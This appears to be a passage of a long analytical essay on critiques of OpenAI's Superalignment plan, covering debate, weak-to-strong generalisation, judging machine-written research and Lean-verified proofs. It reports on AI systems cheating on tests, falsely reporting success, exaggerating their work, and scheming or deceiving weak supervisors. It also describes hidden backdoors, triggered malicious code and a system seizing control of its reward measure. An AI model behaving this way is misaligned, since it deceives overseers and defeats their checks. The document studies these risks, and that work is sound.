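Similar tricks can sway people too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to early information. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the title. The researchers kept only the manipulations that had changed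 at least one AI judge's verdict, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick, as debate is supposed to encourage.

### Obfuscated arguments

An older objection applies even if the judge is careful and unbiased. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run between people. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

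Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong. But if the judge has time to examine only one step, picking one at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. To the judge, the argument looks just like a sound one, because in both cases the opponent cannot point to a mistake.

Breaking the problem into smaller pieces does not necessarily help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a short calculation by an AI can become far too long when written out in steps that people can check. Debaters therefore have to choose one path through the argument and examine only that, which a dishonest debater can exploit. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the dishonest strategy is easy to carry out but may be much harder for the honest side to answer. In 2025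 theorists proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the second system estimates how likely each step is to be true and does not have to find the faulty one. Elasky and colleagues treat this as theoretical work, separate from the kind of debate they tested.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, raised the problem of obfuscated arguments in an online discussion of OpenAI's announcement in July 2023. He had the impression that researchers outside OpenAI had lost interest in debate and similar methods since the problem was discovered, and he asked whether that was why.

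Leike replied that he did not understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds, because there had never been good reason to believe these methods would scale indefinitely. He did not expect such arguments to be a big obstacle for a while in alignment research, the work he cared about most. He thought scalable oversight would provide much, but not all, of what was needed to align a roughly human-level AI researcher. The important question for him was whether a smart system could get something harmful, such as malicious code, past a motivated person with an equally smart assistant.

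Christiano, who had helped invent both RLHF and debate, also thought the methods were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress. He saw obfuscated arguments as a large part of the obstacle, though there was little sign yet that they would be a practical problem with modestly superhuman systems. He was more worried than Leike about letting AI systems judge one another's work by its results. A system rewarded for good results might eventually take control of whatever measures them. Judging its plans before it acts is safer, but the judges may not know everything the system knows about the consequences, so they would reject some good plans.

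Both men were therefore defending the methods as a way to supervise systems at or somewhat above human level. Dai was not satisfied, and asked whether AI companies should have much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build a human-level alignment researcher in four years, since in practice outsiders like him had to show that the plan would fail.

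## Training a strong model with a weaker supervisor

Critiques and debates are meant to improve the judge. OpenAI's second proposal is to leave the judge weaker than the model and study what the model learns from its feedback. Human feedback on code, for example, fits both the rule "Don't write bugs" and the rule "Don't write bugs that humans find". In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike asked how developers could push a model towards the first rule, and found it puzzling that so few people had studied this.

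If a model learned to give its best guess at the truth on questions people can answer, and kept doing so on questions they can't, people could ask it whether another model's code contained a hidden flaw.

Leike described two experiments his team was running. Both used questions with known answers and kept some answers out of the training. In one, a model trained only on easy questions, which a small model already got right, and researchers tested it on the harder ones. In the other, a small model labeled the questions, making some mistakes, and a larger model trained on those labels. The small model stood in for people and the larger one for a system smarter than people.

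### The December 2023 experiments

Collin Burns and eleven colleagues, including Leike and Sutskever, published the results in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the Superalignment team's first paper. Their main experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for half of the data, then have it label the other half. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the small model's labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
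3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the small model and the ceiling that the student covers:

gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

If the small model gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the score is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1, which means that the supervisor's mistakes didn't lower its accuracy.

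A student might beat its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from its original training on text. A model that can write complicated code can probably also partly judge whether the code does what the user asked. Training on the labels then only has to teach the student which of its abilities to use.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that nobody had yet trained to follow instructions. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. The results differed a lot between the three kinds of task:

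| Task | What the model predicts | Gap recovered | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Whether an answer or statement is right | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
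| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two replies a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Changes little |

The last row matters most for OpenAI's argument, because training a reward model is a central step of RLHF. It also shows the weakest result. The "correct" labels in this task were people's preferences, so even a student that recovered the whole gap would only have learned to predict human raters, including their mistakes.

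In chess, some large students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse at puzzles than they had been before training on any. The researchers got better results with a chain of models, each labeling puzzles to train a somewhat larger one, up to the largest. This was a small test of the idea behind OpenAI's bootstrapping loop. The chain helped considerably in chess, but in early experiments it helped only slightly on language tasks, and it did not help at all on chat preferences. The paper concludes that simple bootstrapping will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

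For chat preferences, training the student first on the conversations, without showing which replies people had preferred, raised the share of the gap it recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Some of those replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have given the student some help that a real superhuman system would not get.

### Letting the student disagree

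The most successful method on the language tasks was an added confidence loss, which rewards the student for sticking to its own answers. Ordinary training pulls the student's prediction towards the supervisor's label. With the added loss, the target becomes a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as yes (1) or no (0), however unsure the student was. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 70% chance that a statement is true, while the student thinks 10%, which counts as a no. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%. Ordinary training would pull the student up towards 70%. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns the task from its supervisor and later relies more on its own answers.

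This raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It made little difference or did some harm when the two models were close in size. OpenAI's post announcing *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* says the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

The method also relied on knowing what share of the right answers were yes. The researchers had balanced the data so that half were yes and half no, and they set the student's threshold for "yes" to match. Someone checking real programs for back doors would not know what share of the programs had one.

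A more basic difficulty is that the added loss reinforces the student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong. It helps when the student's answers are better than its supervisor's, and Burns and colleagues could see that it was helping because they had the correct answers. If a superhuman model's answers differed from people's, its developer would have to decide which were right, which is the problem the method was supposed to avoid.

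### Which mistakes a student copies

Training on a supervisor's labels rewards the student for matching them, errors included. With unlimited data, the student should become a perfect copy of its supervisor and recover none of the gap. Students with much weaker supervisors did start to copy them in this way. Their accuracy often rose at first and then fell before they had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

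Larger student models repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to learn those errors. They suspected that one model's errors are hard for another model to predict, at least from limited data.

To test this, they compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, the supervisor used only part of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it hardly improved on them.

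In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every question, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could now match every label by agreeing, so training in effect taught it to agree with whatever opinion came with the question. The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

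This is a serious problem for the comparison with people. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are likely to be very good at predicting what a person would say, including a person's mistakes. Nobody had trained the models in these experiments to predict what a smaller model would say. The paper acknowledges that this difference may have inflated its results.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) provides a small piece of evidence for the same conclusion from a task with human labels. Models guessed a blogger's gender from their writing, which models do much better than people. Giving a model examples labelled by people did not bring out its full ability. This is only one task, and the researchers put the examples in the prompt rather than training the model on them.

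The other main limit is that the students may already have seen much of what they were tested on, such as school science questions, which are common on the internet. A superhuman system's most important knowledge might not appear in human writing, and could be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues tried to address this with image models that had learned from pictures without category names. An older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time supervised one of them. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered 41.5% of the gap. The effect therefore doesn't depend on having seen the answers in text, although recognising objects in photographs is something people do well.

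### From easy questions to hard ones

Leike's other experiment avoids wrong labels by having people supervise only the questions they can answer reliably. Developers hope that the model will apply what it learned to the rest. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that open models of up to 70 billion parameters often did well on hard questions after training on easy ones, sometimes as well as models trained on hard ones. The questions ranged from science for eight-year-olds to college-level science and mathematics. Hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more errors, so a developer with a limited budget may do better to collect easy ones, even if the goal is to do well on hard ones.

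*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reported more mixed results from a test on mathematics. A model trained on both easy and hard problems did best overall, but it did worse on the hard problems than a model trained only on easy ones. With reinforcement learning, training only on hard problems worked much worse than training only on easy ones.

Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles that beginners can solve. The models improved on these and on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as before the training or slightly worse.

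Somebody could check the answers to all these "hard" questions, so the experiments show that models can generalise across a range of human difficulty. They cannot directly show whether models also generalise beyond that range.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for conditions under which such methods fail. They tested easy-to-hard training and several methods that use no labels. In one test, a model had to choose the correct solution to a maths problem from two options, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

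The model seems to learn whichever feature stands out most, and somebody's approval stands out more than punctuation. When the researchers asked whether statements from a fact-checking website were true, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This is the same choice as the one between Leike's two rules. "Correct" and "what people approve of" can both fit the training data, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing has learned the second very well.

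Easy-to-hard training had one clear success, in telling malicious computer commands from safe ones when nearly all available examples were safe. Other methods did poorly, but a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on simple comparisons of numbers ranked a malicious command as more suspicious than a safe one about 87% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model did so only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

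Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods precisely where they have no correct answers to compare with. They did not test weak-to-strong training itself, but point out that it uses confidence losses similar to some of the methods they tested.

Labels are still necessary when people want something a model could not guess. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked a model to pick the better of two poems without telling it about this preference. Their label-free method did no better than chance. In its plan, OpenAI assumed that concepts such as honesty would be more natural to a future model than the preference for sun poems, so a modest amount of flawed supervision would be enough for the model to identify them.

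### Replications and theory

The basic effect has held up well. EleutherAI, a group that studies openly available models, had a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where the models had room to improve. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI had also seen little benefit from it at about this size. EleutherAI tried several other changes, such as having the student relabel its own training data and removing suspicious-looking labels, but none helped consistently.

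Chat preferences have remained difficult for methods designed by people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a different set of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap, while AI agents later recovered 97% on the same problem.

Theory helps to explain why the effect occurs and when it should disappear. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) links the student's improvement to its "misfit", which is how far its predictions remain from the supervisor's labels after training. For numerical predictions, and under fairly strong assumptions, the relation is

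student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where all three are average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The proof assumes that the student can express the right answer but not necessarily the supervisor's mistakes. It therefore settles on the closest thing to the labels that it can express, and this is nearer to the truth than the labels are. If it can express the mistakes too, it can match the labels exactly. The misfit is then zero and the guaranteed improvement disappears, much as it did when Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's verdict in the question.

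The same paper shows that a larger model is not always the stronger one. When the researchers gave both models little data for their initial training, the simpler model learned more useful features and became the stronger of the two.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for models that predict probabilities. It also finds that the supervisor has to be fairly good, with confidence that matches how often it is right, and that too much training makes the student copy the supervisor's errors.

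Students regularly do better than the models that supervised them, so the argument's unstated premise that flawed supervision produces flawed behaviour is false as a general rule. It is much closer to the truth when the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern that the student can easily learn. This agrees with the mathematics of RLHF, where random errors largely cancel out and shared ones do not. A model that has learned from human writing can probably learn the pattern in people's mistakes easily. The experiments therefore weaken OpenAI's argument less than the 80% figure might suggest, and the poor results on chat preferences support it. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

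### From a higher score to a trustworthy model

A student that recovers half of the gap can still be hard to supervise. For example, a supervisor might answer 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its student 75. In the simplest case, the student keeps the supervisor's 60 correct answers and corrects 15 of its 40 mistakes. The supervisor shares the student's remaining 25 mistakes, so if it reviews the student's work, it will miss all of them and object only to the 15 corrections.

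The measure is also an average, so rare disasters barely change it. Suppose a model starts to approve a dangerous back door in one program out of every 10,000. Its accuracy falls by a hundredth of a percentage point. With a 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, the fraction of the gap recovered falls by about 0.0003, which is too small for an experiment of this kind to detect.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examines where a student misbehaves. A student might act well in areas its supervisor knows about and badly in areas the supervisor doesn't, particularly if its training includes a second goal that conflicts with the first. To look for this, the researchers compare a student trained on both goals with one trained only on the first. They count the cases the supervisor doesn't understand that the single-goal student handles well but the two-goal student gets wrong. They call this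 pattern "weak-to-strong deception", although a model could show it without intending to deceive. Two students with the same overall score could differ greatly on this count.

The students in the 2023 paper only had to predict labels, but a reward model also has to withstand reward hacking when another model trains on its scores. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike called the students' robustness to this kind of training an important question that his team had not yet studied.

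He was also uneasy about relying on the method where nobody can check the answers, which he called a "leap of faith on generalization". He thought a superhuman model would probably understand when people were taking this leap, and that this would be "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". The 2023 paper had set this danger aside by assuming that models finish their initial training with no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive anyone.

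Leike therefore saw weak-to-strong training as one tool among several. Human judges could use AI assistants to produce better labels, and a strong model could then generalise from those labels. Or developers could keep a weak-to-strong copy to check their main model's claims. A model that lied would have to give answers consistent with that copy, with its own answers to differently worded questions, and with whatever researchers could see of its internals.

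He also roughly estimated how large a gap the methods had to cover. The models his team aimed to align might have up to 10,000 times the effective training compute of a human-level one. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and the fact that judging work is easier than doing it might cover another factor of 10 to 100. Scalable oversight and other techniques would have to cover the remaining factor of 10 to 100. He estimated that superintelligence was more than ten billion times beyond human level, and he left the task of aligning it to the automated researchers.

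Ansh, a researcher who discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, thought it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on a scheming model, meaning one that pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals. He suggested avoiding some of the problem by training models in fields that are as difficult as alignment research but where people can judge the work well, which might include cryptography. The model would then have to carry good behaviour from one hard subject to another, rather than from work people can judge to work they can't. He thought this would probably be easier, but acknowledged that a scheming model could tell the two subjects apart and behave well only in the one that people could check.

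## The objection that people cannot reliably judge alignment research

However OpenAI trained an automated researcher, people would still have to recognise good alignment research when it produced some. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay published seven months before the announcement, Leike argued that they could. He claimed that "evaluation is easier than generation", meaning that judging a piece of work usually takes much less effort than producing it. If this is true of alignment research, machines can do most of the research while people concentrate on judging it.

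Leike gave examples from several fields, and in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* Mowshowitz disputed each of them.

| Field | Leike's example | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Formal problems | Many puzzles are hard to solve, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution | This requires an exactly stated problem, with solutions that either work or don't |
| Games | Spectators can tell who is ahead in a match they could never play | In chess, judging a position takes almost the same skill as playing it |
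| Products | Buyers can compare smartphones they could not build | Building Twitter may be easier than judging its effects on society |
| Jobs | Employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working | Sales figures are easy to judge, but long-term effects can be much harder |

Leike thought his examples strongly suggested, but did not prove, that alignment research is easier to judge than to do. He added that if it were not, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. This shows why people need to be able to recognise good research, but it is not evidence that they can.

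He also listed exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Most buyers cannot check what is in a nutritional supplement, and Leike noted that poor products often flood such markets. Deliberately deceptive work is especially hard to judge. For example, an attacker who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a back door in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will miss it. If reviewers are afraid to run a program because it might be malicious, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

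Mowshowitz thought that even if 99% of tasks are easy to judge, the trouble will come from the other 1%, where a system could get away with deceiving people. A reader of Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* had likewise objected that training on reviewers' approval also rewards fooling them. Leike accepted that any measure of research quality would fail if developers optimized for it too strongly, but expected some measures to remain useful for a while.

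### What 77% agreement means

Leike's most relevant example was peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When NeurIPS tested its process by having two committees assess the same papers, the committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting the most highly rated ones.

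Mowshowitz thought the comparison of hours was misleading. Painting a house might take 20 hours and judging the colour 20 seconds, but very little of the 20 hours goes into choosing the colour. Similarly, scientists spend much of their time on paperwork and writing up results. He also called 77% agreement "actually pretty terrible", because it meant at least one verdict in eight was wrong.

To see where such a figure comes from, suppose that both committees are right with the same probability, p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

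p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

This gives p ≈ 0.867, so each committee errs about 13% of the time.

The true error rate could be higher, because two committees also agree when they make the same mistake. If both were wrong on the same 10% of papers, each would be wrong on 21.5% overall, and they would still agree on 77%. Some agreement is also due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. A committee also judges whether a paper deserves a place at a conference, which is different from judging whether its claims are true.

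An error rate of 13% does more harm when good work is rare. Suppose only one in 20 machine-written proposals is sound. A committee with that error rate would approve about 87% of the sound proposals and 13% of the unsound ones, so about three-quarters of those it approved would be unsound. If three committees had to approve each proposal, the unsound share would fall to about 6%, but only if their mistakes were independent.

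### A client who cannot judge the expert

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people may not know what to ask for. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, but the client knows too little to understand why. Wentworth thought people handing alignment research to AI would be in the client's position, and that their ignorance would limit the results more than any weakness of the AI.

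In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces whatever text would likely follow that question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and reports that it is only predicting text. Their boss concludes that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so they can trust the answer, even though the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan would work. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

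The same ignorance would affect training, because raters who cannot distinguish expert work on alignment from confident nonsense cannot reliably reward the expert work. A better interface could prevent some mistakes, but its designer would have to know which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth's advice to anyone hoping to hand the research over to AI was to learn more about aligning systems much smarter than people. He thought even partial knowledge would make errors less likely.

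A later reviewer on LessWrong replied that Wentworth had not dealt with the main reason for hope, that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer argued that if this were mostly false, people with correct ideas would be no better at convincing others than people with wrong ones. The reviewer suggested training an AI to explain its answers as clearly as possible, but said that people who aren't experts in alignment could not test whether the explanations were still reliable on that subject. The reviewer thought the approach might work for a developer that moved one step at a time with strong safeguards, but that a reckless company might follow reckless advice from its AI.

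OpenAI's researchers knew far more than the client in the sketch, since they had helped invent the methods then in use. Wentworth's argument applies to them mainly because nobody has experience with systems much smarter than people.

### How the team would notice that it was failing

Wentworth's client does not notice that anything has gone wrong, so trying again would not help. Yudkowsky raised the same problem when he asked Leike how the team would know if it was failing. Leike named three things to watch: the alignment of GPT-5, progress on parts of the research plan such as scalable oversight, and how quickly AI was developing.

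Mowshowitz agreed that it made sense to compare progress in alignment with progress in AI. But he thought that a bad method could look good on GPT-5, and that a good one could look bad because GPT-5 might not be smart enough to carry out a method that would work on a more capable system.

Leike's signs would probably show whether the team was stuck, but they are less likely to show whether it had wrongly concluded that it had succeeded. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at UK AISI, distinguish these two outcomes in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. If nobody finds a way to align the next system, its developers at least know that they have failed. But if nobody notices a serious error in their research, they may release a misaligned system believing it is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research.

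Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained that OpenAI's announcement did not admit this difficulty. He thought the plan looked little better than hoping that the AI would figure it out. He would have been more reassured if OpenAI had written that it would be "extremely difficult to tell" whether it had succeeded, and that AI could become dangerous long before it was useful for safety research. OpenAI had published much the same warning about danger in 2022, and Leike raised a similar worry about judging success in his interviews that summer.

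### Judging plans or judging results

People can judge a machine's proposal by reading it before acting on it, or by trying it and looking at the results. In the online discussion of OpenAI's announcement, Christiano explained why neither method is fully satisfactory.

Leike's essay illustrates the difficulty with an AI system that predicts biological processes very well but cannot explain its predictions to people. The system designs a new drug. Reviewers who see only the design cannot tell whether the drug is safe, so they have to reject it even if it is. A trial on people would provide evidence but would miss side effects that take many years to appear.

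Rejecting safe drugs and other sound proposals reduces performance, and Christiano saw a large loss of this kind as a warning sign in itself. Such a loss means the system understands things its judges do not, which could also help it deceive them.

Judging by results avoids this loss, but it could reward a system for taking control of whatever measures the results, which was Christiano's main worry. A milder version of the problem arises if developers reward an automated researcher whenever its successor does well on an honesty test. The researcher would then get the same reward for teaching the successor to recognise the test as for making it honest.

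Leike was willing to give up some performance. If a system's code relied on a hunch that the system could not support with evidence, he wanted an AI assistant to point this out and people to discard the code, even if the hunch was right. Running the code would give people more evidence, but Mowshowitz doubted that this would help much, because a harmful part could stay inactive until some condition triggered it.

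Christiano did not think either problem was serious in 2023. He found it very plausible that AI systems could do huge amounts of research before they posed a significant risk of taking control. He expected developers to combine both kinds of judgement and adjust the mixture as they learned what was risky. Mowshowitz objected that gradual adjustment assumes methods fail gradually. If the methods mostly stop working once systems reach a certain level of ability, developers may not get a warning in time to adjust.

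### A proof that nobody had to read

Leike's 2022 essay also describes a safe helper whose work people would not have to judge. This program would take an exact mathematical statement and return a proof or a counterexample, which a second program would check. Mowshowitz agreed that this would be useful and might not be dangerous, but asked why anyone would call it a human-level researcher.

By late 2026, AI systems could do this for some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company fully formulated its results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.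 He had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files.

The people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. In a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they give four reasons for their confidence:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was part of Mathlib, and experts had carefully examined it.
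2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. It proves that exact statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several separately written programs checked the proof and accepted it.

In the last step, one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People took much longer to understand the proof. On 22 November Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, posted a 265-page draft guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. According to his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the draft still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

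This is about the strongest support Leike's claim could have. People established that a machine's proof was correct although they could not have produced it and had not yet understood it. They did not have to trust the machine, because they ran the final checks on an inert copy of the proof, which any malicious code hidden in the original files could not affect.

Human judgement was still necessary for the first of the four points. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version of this statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can easily spot this mistake in two lines of code. But the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous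 problem, depended on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not in Mathlib.

A correct proof may also prove less than its readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its theorems. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanied. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have been misled.

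Proof checkers can have faults too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in them that year. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen any AI agent try this without being told to. He responded by writing a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. He could do this because logic defines exactly what a valid proof is, but nobody has a comparable definition of an aligned AI system.

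### Research with and without a checker

Computers can check some alignment research, including theorems about how AI systems learn and proofs that software is secure. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business uses the Lean programming language to prove security properties of Cedar, its system for writing rules about who may access what. It then tests the working code against the verified model. Developers could do the same for software that restricts what an AI system can access, but they would still have to choose the right properties to prove.

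Other research is judged by a score rather than a proof. In an August 2026 study of ten known alignment failures, such as deception, Anthropic measured how far its automated researchers closed the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that such tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

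Most alignment research cannot be checked with a proof checker or a reliable score. Leike wrote on X in April 2026 that most alignment research "is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating". Bowkis and colleagues use "crisp" for tasks with a clear standard of success, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and "fuzzy" for tasks without one. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, are easy to judge, but Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about those where human judgement is systematically flawed. In alignment research, these include deciding what a test implies about a system's behaviour outside the test, choosing which research to pursue, and combining many findings into one estimate of whether a system is safe.

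Combining findings can go badly wrong even if every finding is correct. Suppose developers think a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are 2 to 1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the model is scheming. A proof checker could confirm this arithmetic, but it couldn't determine how much the papers have in common.

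People also make such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the ones in machine-written research to be harder to find. One reason is that training on human approval leaves in the errors that reviewers miss. An AI system may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems are less reliable on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that exaggerate what they have done, leave out problems and stop early, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. These errors show that AI systems produce misleading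 work even without any plan to sabotage research. People currently catch many of the errors fairly easily, so they are not evidence that human judgement has already failed.

In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but experiments and a better theory later led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on this process, because they might discover their error only after a dangerous system has been released. This is less of a problem for weaker models, whose failures people can survive and study.

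The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that developers first automate the research they can judge by experiments or formal methods. They would then use a very large amount of that research to help them safely automate the rest, which he calls "conceptual alignment research".

One critic replied in the comments on Carlsmith's essay that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. The critic had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found very different figures, which a researcher would have to interpret before learning anything from them. The research Carlsmith would automate first may therefore require much of the judgement he hoped to postpone.

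Carlsmith also conceded that research to make AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. One reason, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that developers can usually measure directly whether a model has become more capable, but not whether it will behave well once people rely on it. Automation could therefore speed up capabilities research before it does much for alignment research.

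## The objection that the first automated researcher would itself bring the danger

An automated alignment researcher might be dangerous to build even if people could judge its work well. OpenAI wanted to deal with superintelligence by first creating a system about as capable as its own researchers, and several critics thought that system would already be dangerous.

### Whether alignment has to come first

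Yudkowsky attacked the idea three months before OpenAI announced the team. In an article for TIME in March 2023, he wrote that OpenAI intended to "make some future AI do our AI alignment homework", and that this plan ought to make any sensible person panic. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he expected the first failure with a superhuman AI to kill everyone. He thought making such a system safe could well take 30 years or more, and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs.

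Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, raised a similar objection when OpenAI announced the team. He told Reuters that the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone got it to work on safety. He said people have to solve alignment "before you build human-level intelligence", because otherwise, by default, they won't control it (*ChatGPT-maker says it is doubling down on preventing AI from ‘going rogue’*, Inquirer Business, 2023).

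Leike answered that alignment "is not binary". He thought that making a roughly human-level system aligned enough to work on the alignment problem was much easier than solving the problem once and for all.

Leike had explained what "aligned enough" might mean in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The system wouldn't have to mention every flaw it detected, provided people had another way to find them, and people would discard any work they could not check rigorously. It would not need an internet connection, contact with many people, memory that lasted between tasks, or permission to run arbitrary code. Developers could also remove abilities it didn't need, which he called "targeted brain damage". He expected these safeguards to add a margin of safety for a while, but not to contain a very smart system trying to break out.

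Some of this doesn't fit the job he described to Filan seven months later, which included writing and running machine learning experiments. A system that trains and tests other models has to run a lot of new code.

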